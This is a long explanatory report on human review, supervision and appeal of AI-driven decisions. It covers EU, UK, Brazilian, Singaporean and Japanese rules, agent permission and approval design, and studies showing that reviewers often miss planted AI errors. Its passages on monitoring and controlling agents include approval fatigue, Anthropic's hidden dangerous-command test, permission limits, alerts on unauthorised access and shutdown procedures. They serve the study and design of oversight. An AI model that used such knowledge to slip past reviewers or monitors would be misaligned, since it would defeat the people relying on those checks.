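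The business normally has a month to respond to a request, and can take two more months if the request is complex. It doesn't have to suspend the decision in the meantime. That delay may be tolerable for someone refused a loan, but a packer who waits a month to get her job back may have missed a rent payment by then.

The packer loses these rights too if a court accepts the warehouse manager's click as human involvement. She would then have no right under Article 22 to ask for the proper review he never gave her.

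A person can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The CJEU relied on this connection in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a customer was refused a phone contract costing ten euros a month. It held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3). The Court also suggested that a useful explanation might state how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result.

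Suppose the company tells a customer that he would have passed if he had lived at his address for two years instead of four months. If he has lived there for six years, he knows what to contest. But the explanation only shows which fact counted against him, not whether it was fair to count it.

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86, for people seriously affected by a decision based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The deployer must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a person made with the system's help, so it could apply to the packer even if the manager's click counts as a human decision. It doesn't entitle her to have anyone reconsider the dismissal.

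Since the United Kingdom relaxed its prohibition on solely automated decisions, the main protection for most people subject to automated decisions there has been the chance to contest a decision after it is made. The safeguards in Article 22C cover every solely automated decision with serious effects, whatever legal ground the business relies on.

### Platform workers in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires people to review decisions before they are made, supervise the system, and handle appeals afterwards. It covers people who find work through an app, including the self-employed. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026.

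A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The platform must also supervise its systems and evaluate, at least every two years, how their decisions affect people. The supervisors need the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. This last rule addresses the pressure to agree with the system, and a manager who lost his bonus for rejecting too many of the software's recommendations would have a good case under it.

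Afterwards, the worker can ask the platform to explain a decision that an automated system made or supported. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If it finds that the decision infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or pay compensation, and take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

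The words "took or supported" mean that a driver like those in the Uber cases can demand an explanation and a review without first proving that the staff in Kraków were only a formality. The last duty is just as valuable, because it obliges the platform to use one driver's complaint to protect others who never complained.

### Brazil's missing words

Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to have a natural person review decisions made solely by automated means. In December 2018, before the law took effect, a presidential measure removed the words *por pessoa natural* ("by a natural person"). Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. The government argued that requiring human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would interfere with credit analysis.

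Brazilians kept the right to request a review, but a lender can apparently comply by running the application through the same model again, or through a second one. If the refusal came from a mistyped income, a second run with the right figure will correct it faster than a loan officer could. An automated review helps much less when the applicant objects to the model itself, or when her best argument is a fact the model has no field for, such as two months in hospital.

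The government was reasonable to worry about cost, but it had milder ways to address this than a veto. The text Bolsonaro vetoed would have let the data protection authority consider a company's size and the volume of data it handled.

### Who appeals and who doesn't

An appeal protects only the people who make one. To appeal, a person has to know that there was a decision, suspect that it was wrong, find out where to complain, and have the time and energy to follow through. The job applicant ranked 310th never hears anything, so she doesn't know there was a decision to appeal.

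In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans, the private health plans for older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests from doctors or patients to approve a treatment, according to KFF, a health policy research group. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed themselves, at least in part, in about 82% of those appeals.

KFF's count shows how little appeals can do by themselves, though it doesn't measure how often AI is wrong, because it includes refusals by people as well as by software. If wrongly refused patients appealed only as often as everyone else, 88% of the wrong refusals would stand even if all their appeals succeeded. Patients with strong cases probably appeal more often than that, but those who are very ill or don't read English well probably appeal less, and they may need the treatment most.

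A business shouldn't take a low number of appeals as evidence that its decisions are good, since people also file few appeals when they can't find the complaints page. A high success rate on appeal suggests, as it did in the UnitedHealth case, that the earlier reviews were poor.

The warehouse company could improve matters at little cost. It could begin the dismissal letter with the reason and the name of a person to call, and delay the dismissal until that person has heard any appeal. If the packer wins her appeal because of a problem with her scanner, the company could also find everyone else who worked at that bench and reopen their cases without waiting for them to ask.

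### Matching the arrangement to the risk

No business can afford to have someone study every output of every system, and nobody would benefit if it did. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* of 2019 was an early guide to choosing how much to involve people. *Singapore's AI Governance Framework*, a blogger's review (greentfrapp, 2019), describes the framework's three arrangements, with a human in, over or out of the loop, and its simple matrix, which crosses the severity of a possible harm with its probability.

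An online shop that recommends groceries is low on both scales, so it can let the system run without anyone approving or watching. An employer whose software recommends dismissals would be high on severity at least. Computer Weekly reported that the Singaporean bank DBS considered the matrix for a model that detects money laundering and chose to put a human over the loop, which gave the model some freedom to decide about transactions by itself.

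The matrix is a sensible start, but it can mislead a business that estimates the probability of an error in one decision and forgets how many decisions the system makes. If an error occurs once in 10,000 cases, a system that handles a million cases a year will make it about 100 times a year.

It also works badly for severe, rare harms. More human involvement doesn't help much if it's the wrong type for the problem. A person who had to approve every decision, for example, would see thousands of correct recommendations for each wrong one and would probably stop checking.

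The second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published in 2020 by Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC), added factors that an organisation can consider, including the nature and reversibility of the harm and whether human involvement is feasible in practice. Reversibility is probably the most useful of these. A dismissal is severe, hard to undo and rarely urgent, so a person should review it first. Freezing a card is urgent and easy to undo, so the bank can act at once, provided that the customer can reach a person by phone. When a shop overcharges two million people by three euros each, only a person who watches the totals can see the harm.

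Japan's approach is similar. The *AI Guidelines for Business* (version 1.2, 2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, are not binding. They advise businesses to match their measures to the impact and probability of harm, and warn that too many measures can also do damage by discouraging the use of AI.

The guidelines recommend measures for review, supervision and appeal, although they don't group them that way. To prevent unfair results, businesses should consider having people intervene in time "rather than letting AI make the decisions alone". For safety, they should keep AI under human control as necessary, with periodic and objective monitoring. They should also, as necessary, give people a chance to report incorrect output and respond properly to anyone an AI evaluation has put at a disadvantage.

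The wording on decisions is close to the duty in Indonesia's circular but weaker, because businesses need only *consider* human intervention and the passage is about unfairness. An AI decision that was fair but wrong would come under the guidelines on safety and accuracy.

The Japanese text addresses automation bias more practically than Article 14 does. It suggests that people should work out their own reasons for approving an AI's judgement before they approve it. The warehouse manager couldn't have done that with only a name and a score on his screen.

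### Software agents

The Japanese guidelines define an AI agent as an AI system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. A clinic gives such an agent the job of rearranging appointments when a doctor falls ill. In one hour, the agent reads 60 patients' records, moves 150 appointments and sends 150 text messages. One patient was due to hear her biopsy result on Tuesday, and the agent postpones her appointment by six weeks.

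A receptionist who had to approve all 360 actions would have ten seconds for each. A supervisor would see a normal morning's work. The patient receives a polite message and doesn't know that another doctor could have seen her on Wednesday, so she doesn't complain. Review, supervision and appeal can therefore all fail when nothing the agent does looks like a decision.

Singapore published guidance on this problem in January 2026. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything that agents do at scale. It recommends that organisations choose the points at which an agent must stop and wait for approval:

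- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or final decisions in health care;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, making payments or sending communications;
- unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- anything else the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The clinic would have to apply this list carefully. If every text message counts as an irreversible communication, the receptionist is back to 150 approvals an hour. The item on unusual behaviour would help the biopsy patient much more. If the agent moves most appointments by three or four days, a six-week delay stands out, and the receptionist might get only two or three such requests in a morning.

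IMDA also advises organisations to give human reviewers short, clear requests instead of long logs, train them to recognise common failures, and audit their approvals regularly. Automated monitoring should run alongside the reviewers and raise an alert when, for example, an agent tries to open a system it has no permission to use. An update in May made human approvals one of the core components of an agent and suggested tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

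### How often people just click "approve"

The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of the requests, according to an early figure discussed in *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

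A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of these commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer might also approve 97% of them. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

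An automated check that Anthropic has since made the default for many users blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so also asking a person to approve each command would have raised the total to 943.

These are a company's figures about its own product, and they support a change that makes the product more convenient to use. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own files were at risk would presumably check more carefully. But the refusal rate would have to be several times higher for approving each command to be a good safeguard, and the decline after fifty requests is consistent with fatigue.

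Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger. Still, a person can understand a plan and disagree with it, whereas someone asked to approve a fortieth command in a row just wants to get on with the work. IMDA likewise suggests that a person may do better to edit an agent's plan before the agent starts than to approve or reject it. The receptionist could have read a plan such as "move all of Tuesday's patients to the next free date" and added "except those waiting for test results".

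Too many permission requests can also leave a business with no approval at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which control a computer directly. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Permissions and the power to stop

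Unlike approval, a limit on what an agent can do doesn't depend on anyone's attention. If the clinic's agent has no access to appointments about test results, it can't move the biopsy patient's appointment, however busy the receptionist is. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and making it follow a set procedure where one exists. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Otherwise a receptionist who isn't allowed to change a prescription could get the agent to do it.

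The guidance also gives each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it. When the patient's doctor asks in March why nobody told her about the biopsy, the clinic should be able to find out which agent moved the patient's appointment and on whose behalf.

Japan's two ministries ask businesses to use AI only within the range they can control, and to decide in advance how they will respond if a system becomes unsafe. For an agent, that means someone must be able to stop it, which is harder than stopping a system that only produces scores. Suppose the receptionist notices the problem and switches the agent off after it has cancelled 90 appointments but rebooked only 70, leaving 20 patients without one. IMDA recommends preparing procedures to take a faulty agent offline and limit the damage, and Article 14 requires that a high-risk system can halt "in a safe state".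 The clinic could meet that standard by having the agent book each new appointment before it cancels the old one.

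## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of AI

The clinic's receptionist can switch off a faulty agent only if she notices the fault. It is hard to tell from ordinary work how often people in her position notice faults, because nobody records the errors they miss. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they know which advice is wrong, often because they introduced the errors themselves, and count how many people follow the wrong advice.

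*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that following wrong advice is an error of commission and missing a problem the machine didn't flag is an error of omission. Automation bias produces both. Reviewers can also reject correct advice, and researchers call the habit of doing so algorithm aversion. A manager who rejected every dismissal the software recommended would never follow wrong advice, but his review would be useless because he would reject correct advice too.

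### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist applicants for 16 occupations, from sales engineer to housekeeper. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Two applicants were white men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Other volunteers had rated the work histories beforehand, so the researchers knew these four were about equally qualified. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any shortlist that included him.

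The participants chose once without advice and then three times with recommendations that looked like an AI's but came from the researchers. One set of recommendations was even-handed, another had a moderate bias based on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés, and the third recommended only men from one group.

Without advice, or with even-handed advice, people chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the AI recommended only white men for a well-paid job, the chance that a shortlist had a white majority rose from 49% to 90%, and when it recommended only non-white men, the chance fell to 9%. When the AI had a more moderate bias, favouring white men for well-paid jobs about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even people who thought the advice was poor changed their choices a good deal when the AI recommended only non-white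 men for these jobs.

These results are only weak evidence against the reviewers. The four applicants were equally good, so a participant who let the AI choose between them didn't misjudge any of them. The discrimination appeared in the pattern across hundreds of shortlists, and each participant saw only four shortlists. A recruiter who fills one vacancy at a time is in much the same position, so a business can't expect her to detect this kind of bias, however careful she is. The participants were members of the public, but those who had hired people before did no better.

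In the European Commission Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for work, and decided how much of a sum to pay back to a lender.

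About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

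The warning seems to have had little effect, because people followed the two models equally often. Professionals who decided without a model somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair model did not, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

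Yet the professionals didn't defer much to either model. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more with a model than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals' scepticism didn't make them good reviewers, because they overrode the model so often that they lost the benefit of its accuracy and didn't choose their overrides well enough to remove its bias.

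### Doctors advised by language models

Medical advice about one person can be plainly wrong, unlike a choice between equally good applicants. In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial of whether doctors notice wrong advice from ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

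Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where its advice was sound, it must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Wrong recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

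*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested doctors with mistakes the AI made on its own. In the study, 46 doctors in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the doctor saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA and the medical sources it cited. The doctor judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

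CORA helped overall. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected 110 wrong answers while changing 23 right ones to wrong ones. But in 48 cases the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these the doctor gave up the right answer. This happened in 15 of the 23 cases where the doctor believed that a source supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of the other 25.

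The doctors had good reason to give weight to a supporting source. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting source, and 66% of the time when they didn't. Relying on such sources therefore improves most decisions, but it does harm when CORA is wrong despite a supporting source. These percentages rest on small numbers, though, and the doctors judged which sources were supportive. Some may have misread the source and the question in the same way, in which case the citation didn't cause the mistake.

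Doctors can also gain too little from advice that is mostly right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Some could use a language model as well as their usual resources, and the rest had only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

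Later trials have found more benefit from pairing doctors with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The doctor and the model together did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

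### What earlier studies found

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether American defendants would commit a crime or miss their court date if released before trial. Workers who saw a computer's risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate the score was, or how accurate they were themselves. They responded to the score unevenly, in ways that raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

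Walter (2023) cited a 2022 online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. He argued that the EU's AI Act took no account of such human mistakes, and that businesses should use human supervisors only where they have been shown to prevent harm.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast cancer risk, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

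Experience therefore helped a good deal, but even the experts got more than half of these cases wrong. The 46% figure isn't a reliable forecast for a business's own staff, since there was no real product and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The ten correct suggestions at the start are more realistic than they may seem, because any system good enough to buy will be right often enough in its first weeks that users come to trust it.

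Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The latter difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

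This finding should be applied with care to reviewers whose job is to stop serious harm, because the experiments covered many types of task and few of them copied that work. An average score also treats all errors alike, but a reviewer who makes ten more trivial errors and catches a fatal one may be worth having. Still, the newer trials fit the pattern. CORA alone was right on roughly 88% of the questions that three doctors rated, while doctors with its help were right on about 83% of the full set. *AI Consilium* also reports that doctors with a language model outperformed doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis in meta-analyses from 2026. That doesn't contradict Vaccaro's result, because these analyses compared the pair with the doctor alone, not with whichever of the doctor and the model did better.

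### Why people miss the errors

One reason is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. A loan officer who would have judged an applicant a fair risk from the file alone may treat a gap in employment as a warning sign if she has already seen "high risk" on the screen. Anchoring could explain why Wilson's participants moved towards advice they thought was poor, although the experiment didn't isolate it from other causes.

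Reviewers also defer to AI because checking its advice takes effort, which the advice was supposed to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. If the advice is right 19 times out of 20 and a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer spends more than three hours, on average, for every error she could find. If she has other work to do, she may sensibly decide to spend the time on that. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

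Reviewers may also check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. The researchers recorded what the participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it. In earlier interviews and observations for the same study, 12 other people accepted plausible results without examining them thoroughly and realised this only in retrospect.

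Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor guide to the quality of their reviews. If an employer asks whether they check the AI's work properly, reviewers who miss many errors may honestly say yes.

People who watch for a rare signal also detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as they keep watching, according to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30% of the time when one in a hundred did.

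The last mechanism is loss of skill, which happens over months. A doctor who always has help with a task gets less practice at doing it alone, and she needs that skill to judge whether the help is right. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

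That is a worrying fall in a short time, but the study only compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. It also measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, and did not test whether the same doctors had become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. That seems likely, since a doctor who overlooks a growth is unlikely to notice that the AI has missed it too.

### Explanations

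The most commonly suggested remedy is to have the AI provide explanations for its answers. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, and reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. If the explanation for rejecting an applicant is that she has no driving licence, a recruiter can quickly check her application and see that she has one. If the explanation is that her "career trajectory" counted for 14%, the recruiter has no way to check it, but the figure makes the recommendation look more scientific.

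Most of the evidence is discouraging. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another experiment, described by its researchers in The Parliament Magazine, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also had explanations, which showed how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade. The sources that CORA cited worked like an explanation too, helping when CORA was right and harming when it was wrong.

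This suggests that a business should judge an explanation by whether it lets the reviewer check a particular fact. If the warehouse software displayed "score fell on the day scanner 14 first reported a fault", the manager would know to check that scanner.

### Judging before seeing the output

If anchoring is the problem, it should help to have reviewers decide before seeing the AI's answer, much as Japan's guidelines suggest. *Trusting the Tool* reports that such "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance.

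Reviewers who record their own answers before seeing the AI's can still defer to its errors. Chanda's doctors did this, yet they gave up the right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. They might have done worse if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study had no such group. In the 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes, both answering first and seeing the AI's answer first led to better results than conventional resources, so the order may matter less than supporters of answering first hope.

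If a reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer, there is a record of her own judgment, so her employer can see afterwards whether she changed her mind and in which direction. The experiments don't measure this practical advantage. However, she must do the whole job herself every time. That is reasonable for a dismissal, but for two hundred loan applications an hour it would remove most of the reason for using the software.

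### Accountability

People might check more carefully if they had to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students performing simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, didn't have the same effect.

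That is one old laboratory study of students, but it is a useful warning to employers, who often measure speed because it is easy. Who the reviewer answers to also matters. In later interviews and workshops, thirteen of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their idea of fairness, they put the company first. A recruiter who feels accountable to a company that wants the list finished quickly won't necessarily protect the applicants.

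The same professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A business could provide this feedback and guidance more easily than it could change whom its employees feel loyal to.

### Training and warnings

Most of the official tests of meaningful involvement include training. The doctors in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of it and still scored 14 points lower because of the planted errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it shows that training isn't enough, but not that it is useless. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they receive training in AI. But getting more out of good advice is a different skill from catching bad advice,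 and a course could easily teach only the first.

Before seeing any résumés, some participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person connects racial groups with high or low status. Their later choices followed racial stereotypes less, by about 13%. Employers already use such tests in unconscious bias training, so this would be simple to adopt. The evidence for it is weak, though. The order of the tasks had a detectable effect overall, but no comparison between particular groups was statistically significant, and people's scores on the test didn't predict their decisions. The test may simply have reminded people to think about race.

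General warnings seem to do little. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's study applied equally to all twelve choices, so it gave the professionals no reason to check any one of them more closely than the others.

### Showing uncertainty

A warning about a specific recommendation has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in Qazi's trial, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a red, amber or green light. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere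 from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

This is one of the more promising results for a remedy. A sensible explanation is that a red light directs the doctor's limited attention to the case that needs it. But the trial can't show which part of the package worked. It also relied on other models to recognise the errors, which may be easier when researchers have planted them. If a real error comes from a mistake that is common in medical textbooks, all four models may make it, and the doctor will see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. CORA's supporting citations show what could happen in that case.

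A business that uses such a signal has one AI check another, and a person steps in where they disagree. This may well be a better use of the reviewer's time, but she will pay less attention to the green cases, so somebody should regularly examine a sample of them.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of these experiments used short written cases, and the participants had no real patients or applicants. They couldn't call anyone, ask a colleague or look at the equipment log. In Wilson's and in Green and Chen's experiments, they weren't professionals. Doctors also now use better models than the GPT-4 and GPT-4o that some of the experiments used, and the errors those models still make may not resemble the ones researchers planted.

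Participants in these experiments could catch more or fewer errors than they would at work. Those who are spending their own time on invented cases may check less carefully. But they also know that someone is studying them, and if half of the advice is wrong, they are much more likely to become suspicious than an employee whose system fails once a month.

The best-known encouraging result comes from real work by child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They use a risk score to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

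Unlike the people in the laboratory, those employees did this work every day, had the caller's account of what was happening in the family, and could look up records that the score was supposed to reflect. If the score was low because the system had missed a family's history, they could see that history. This supports the regulators who insist that a reviewer needs information beyond the AI's output. It is weaker evidence that reviewers catch errors that the records available to them don't reveal.

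In a more recent trial, doctors saw patients with the help of a chatbot called PreA. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a computer could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and that the notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers took this as evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. That is reassuring about copying, but the trial planted no errors, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught one.

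### When the AI gets better

As models improve, they will make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to catch for three reasons. First, people are bad at finding rare things. Second, the errors may look more convincing, because an AI that no longer makes obvious mistakes will make only the kind that the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed. Third, reviewers will have learned from experience that the AI is nearly always right, as Dratsch's radiologists did after only ten mammograms.

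Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer catches half of them, so 50 people suffer from an error. A better AI makes ten errors in the same number of decisions, but the reviewer has grown used to approving and catches only one, so nine people suffer. The public is much safer with the better AI, even though the reviewer has become nearly useless. But the business should no longer describe the reviewer as a safeguard, and if the nine errors are very serious, it needs another way to find them.

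The total number of errors can also rise if people use the AI more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that a business has to pay its supervisors more to keep them vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate, presumably because a supervisor who approves everything will rarely be caught. Few businesses are likely to raise supervisors' pay when the AI improves.

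All of this is plausible, but much of it relies on analogy. Wolfe's participants were searching pictures, not reviewing an AI's advice, and Bastani and Cachon's result comes from a model of how people respond to pay. None of the trials with AI advisers described above varied how often the adviser was wrong while keeping its errors equally hard to spot. Dratsch's system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases and Qazi's in 3 of 6, so errors were common in both trials. Anthropic's test of permission requests came closer to testing the effect of rarity, because the dangerous command was rare. But it had no comparison group that met dangerous commands often, so we can't tell from it how much of the testers' poor performance was due to rarity.

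A direct test would show two groups of reviewers the same wrong recommendations, mixing each one with two correct recommendations for the first group and 299 for the second. It would be expensive, because the second group would have to make 30,000 decisions to review 100 wrong recommendations. A large lender or insurer already processes that many cases, so it could run the test on its own reviewers far more cheaply than a university could.

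## How a business can measure whether its reviewers make a difference

A lender that tests its reviewers needs to count the errors they add as well as those they catch. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, describes a hypothetical hospital tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, supervised by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If the doctors always replaced the tool's diagnosis with their own, they would double the share of wrong diagnoses from 10% to 20%. They can improve on the tool only if they overrule it selectively and correct more errors than they add.

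### Errors before and after review

Suppose a lender's AI approves or refuses each application, and a reviewer then checks it. A decision is wrong if the lender, with all the facts and enough time, would have decided otherwise under its own criteria. Three numbers then describe how well the review works:

- *e* is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong.
- *s* is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects.
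- *f* is the share of the AI's right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of decisions wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *s* of those errors but changes a share *f* of the correct decisions to wrong ones. The error rate after review is then *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. The first term is the errors she missed, and the second is the errors she added. Review reduces errors only if *es* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, if she corrects more decisions than she spoils.

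Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loan decisions a month with an AI that gets 5% of them wrong. It could employ either a hasty or a careful team of reviewers. Both teams correct 40% of the AI's errors, but the hasty team also overturns 5% of the AI's correct decisions, while the careful team overturns only 1%.

| Per month | Hasty team (*f* = 5%) | Careful team (*f* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 500 | 500 |
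| AI errors corrected | 200 | 200 |
| Right decisions overturned | 475 | 95 |
| Errors after review | 775 | 395 |
| Override rate | 6.75% | 2.95% |

The hasty team makes the lender's decisions worse, although it catches the same number of errors as the careful one. The break-even point is an *f* of about 2.1%. It is so low because the AI's right decisions outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1, so overturning even a small share of the right ones adds many errors.

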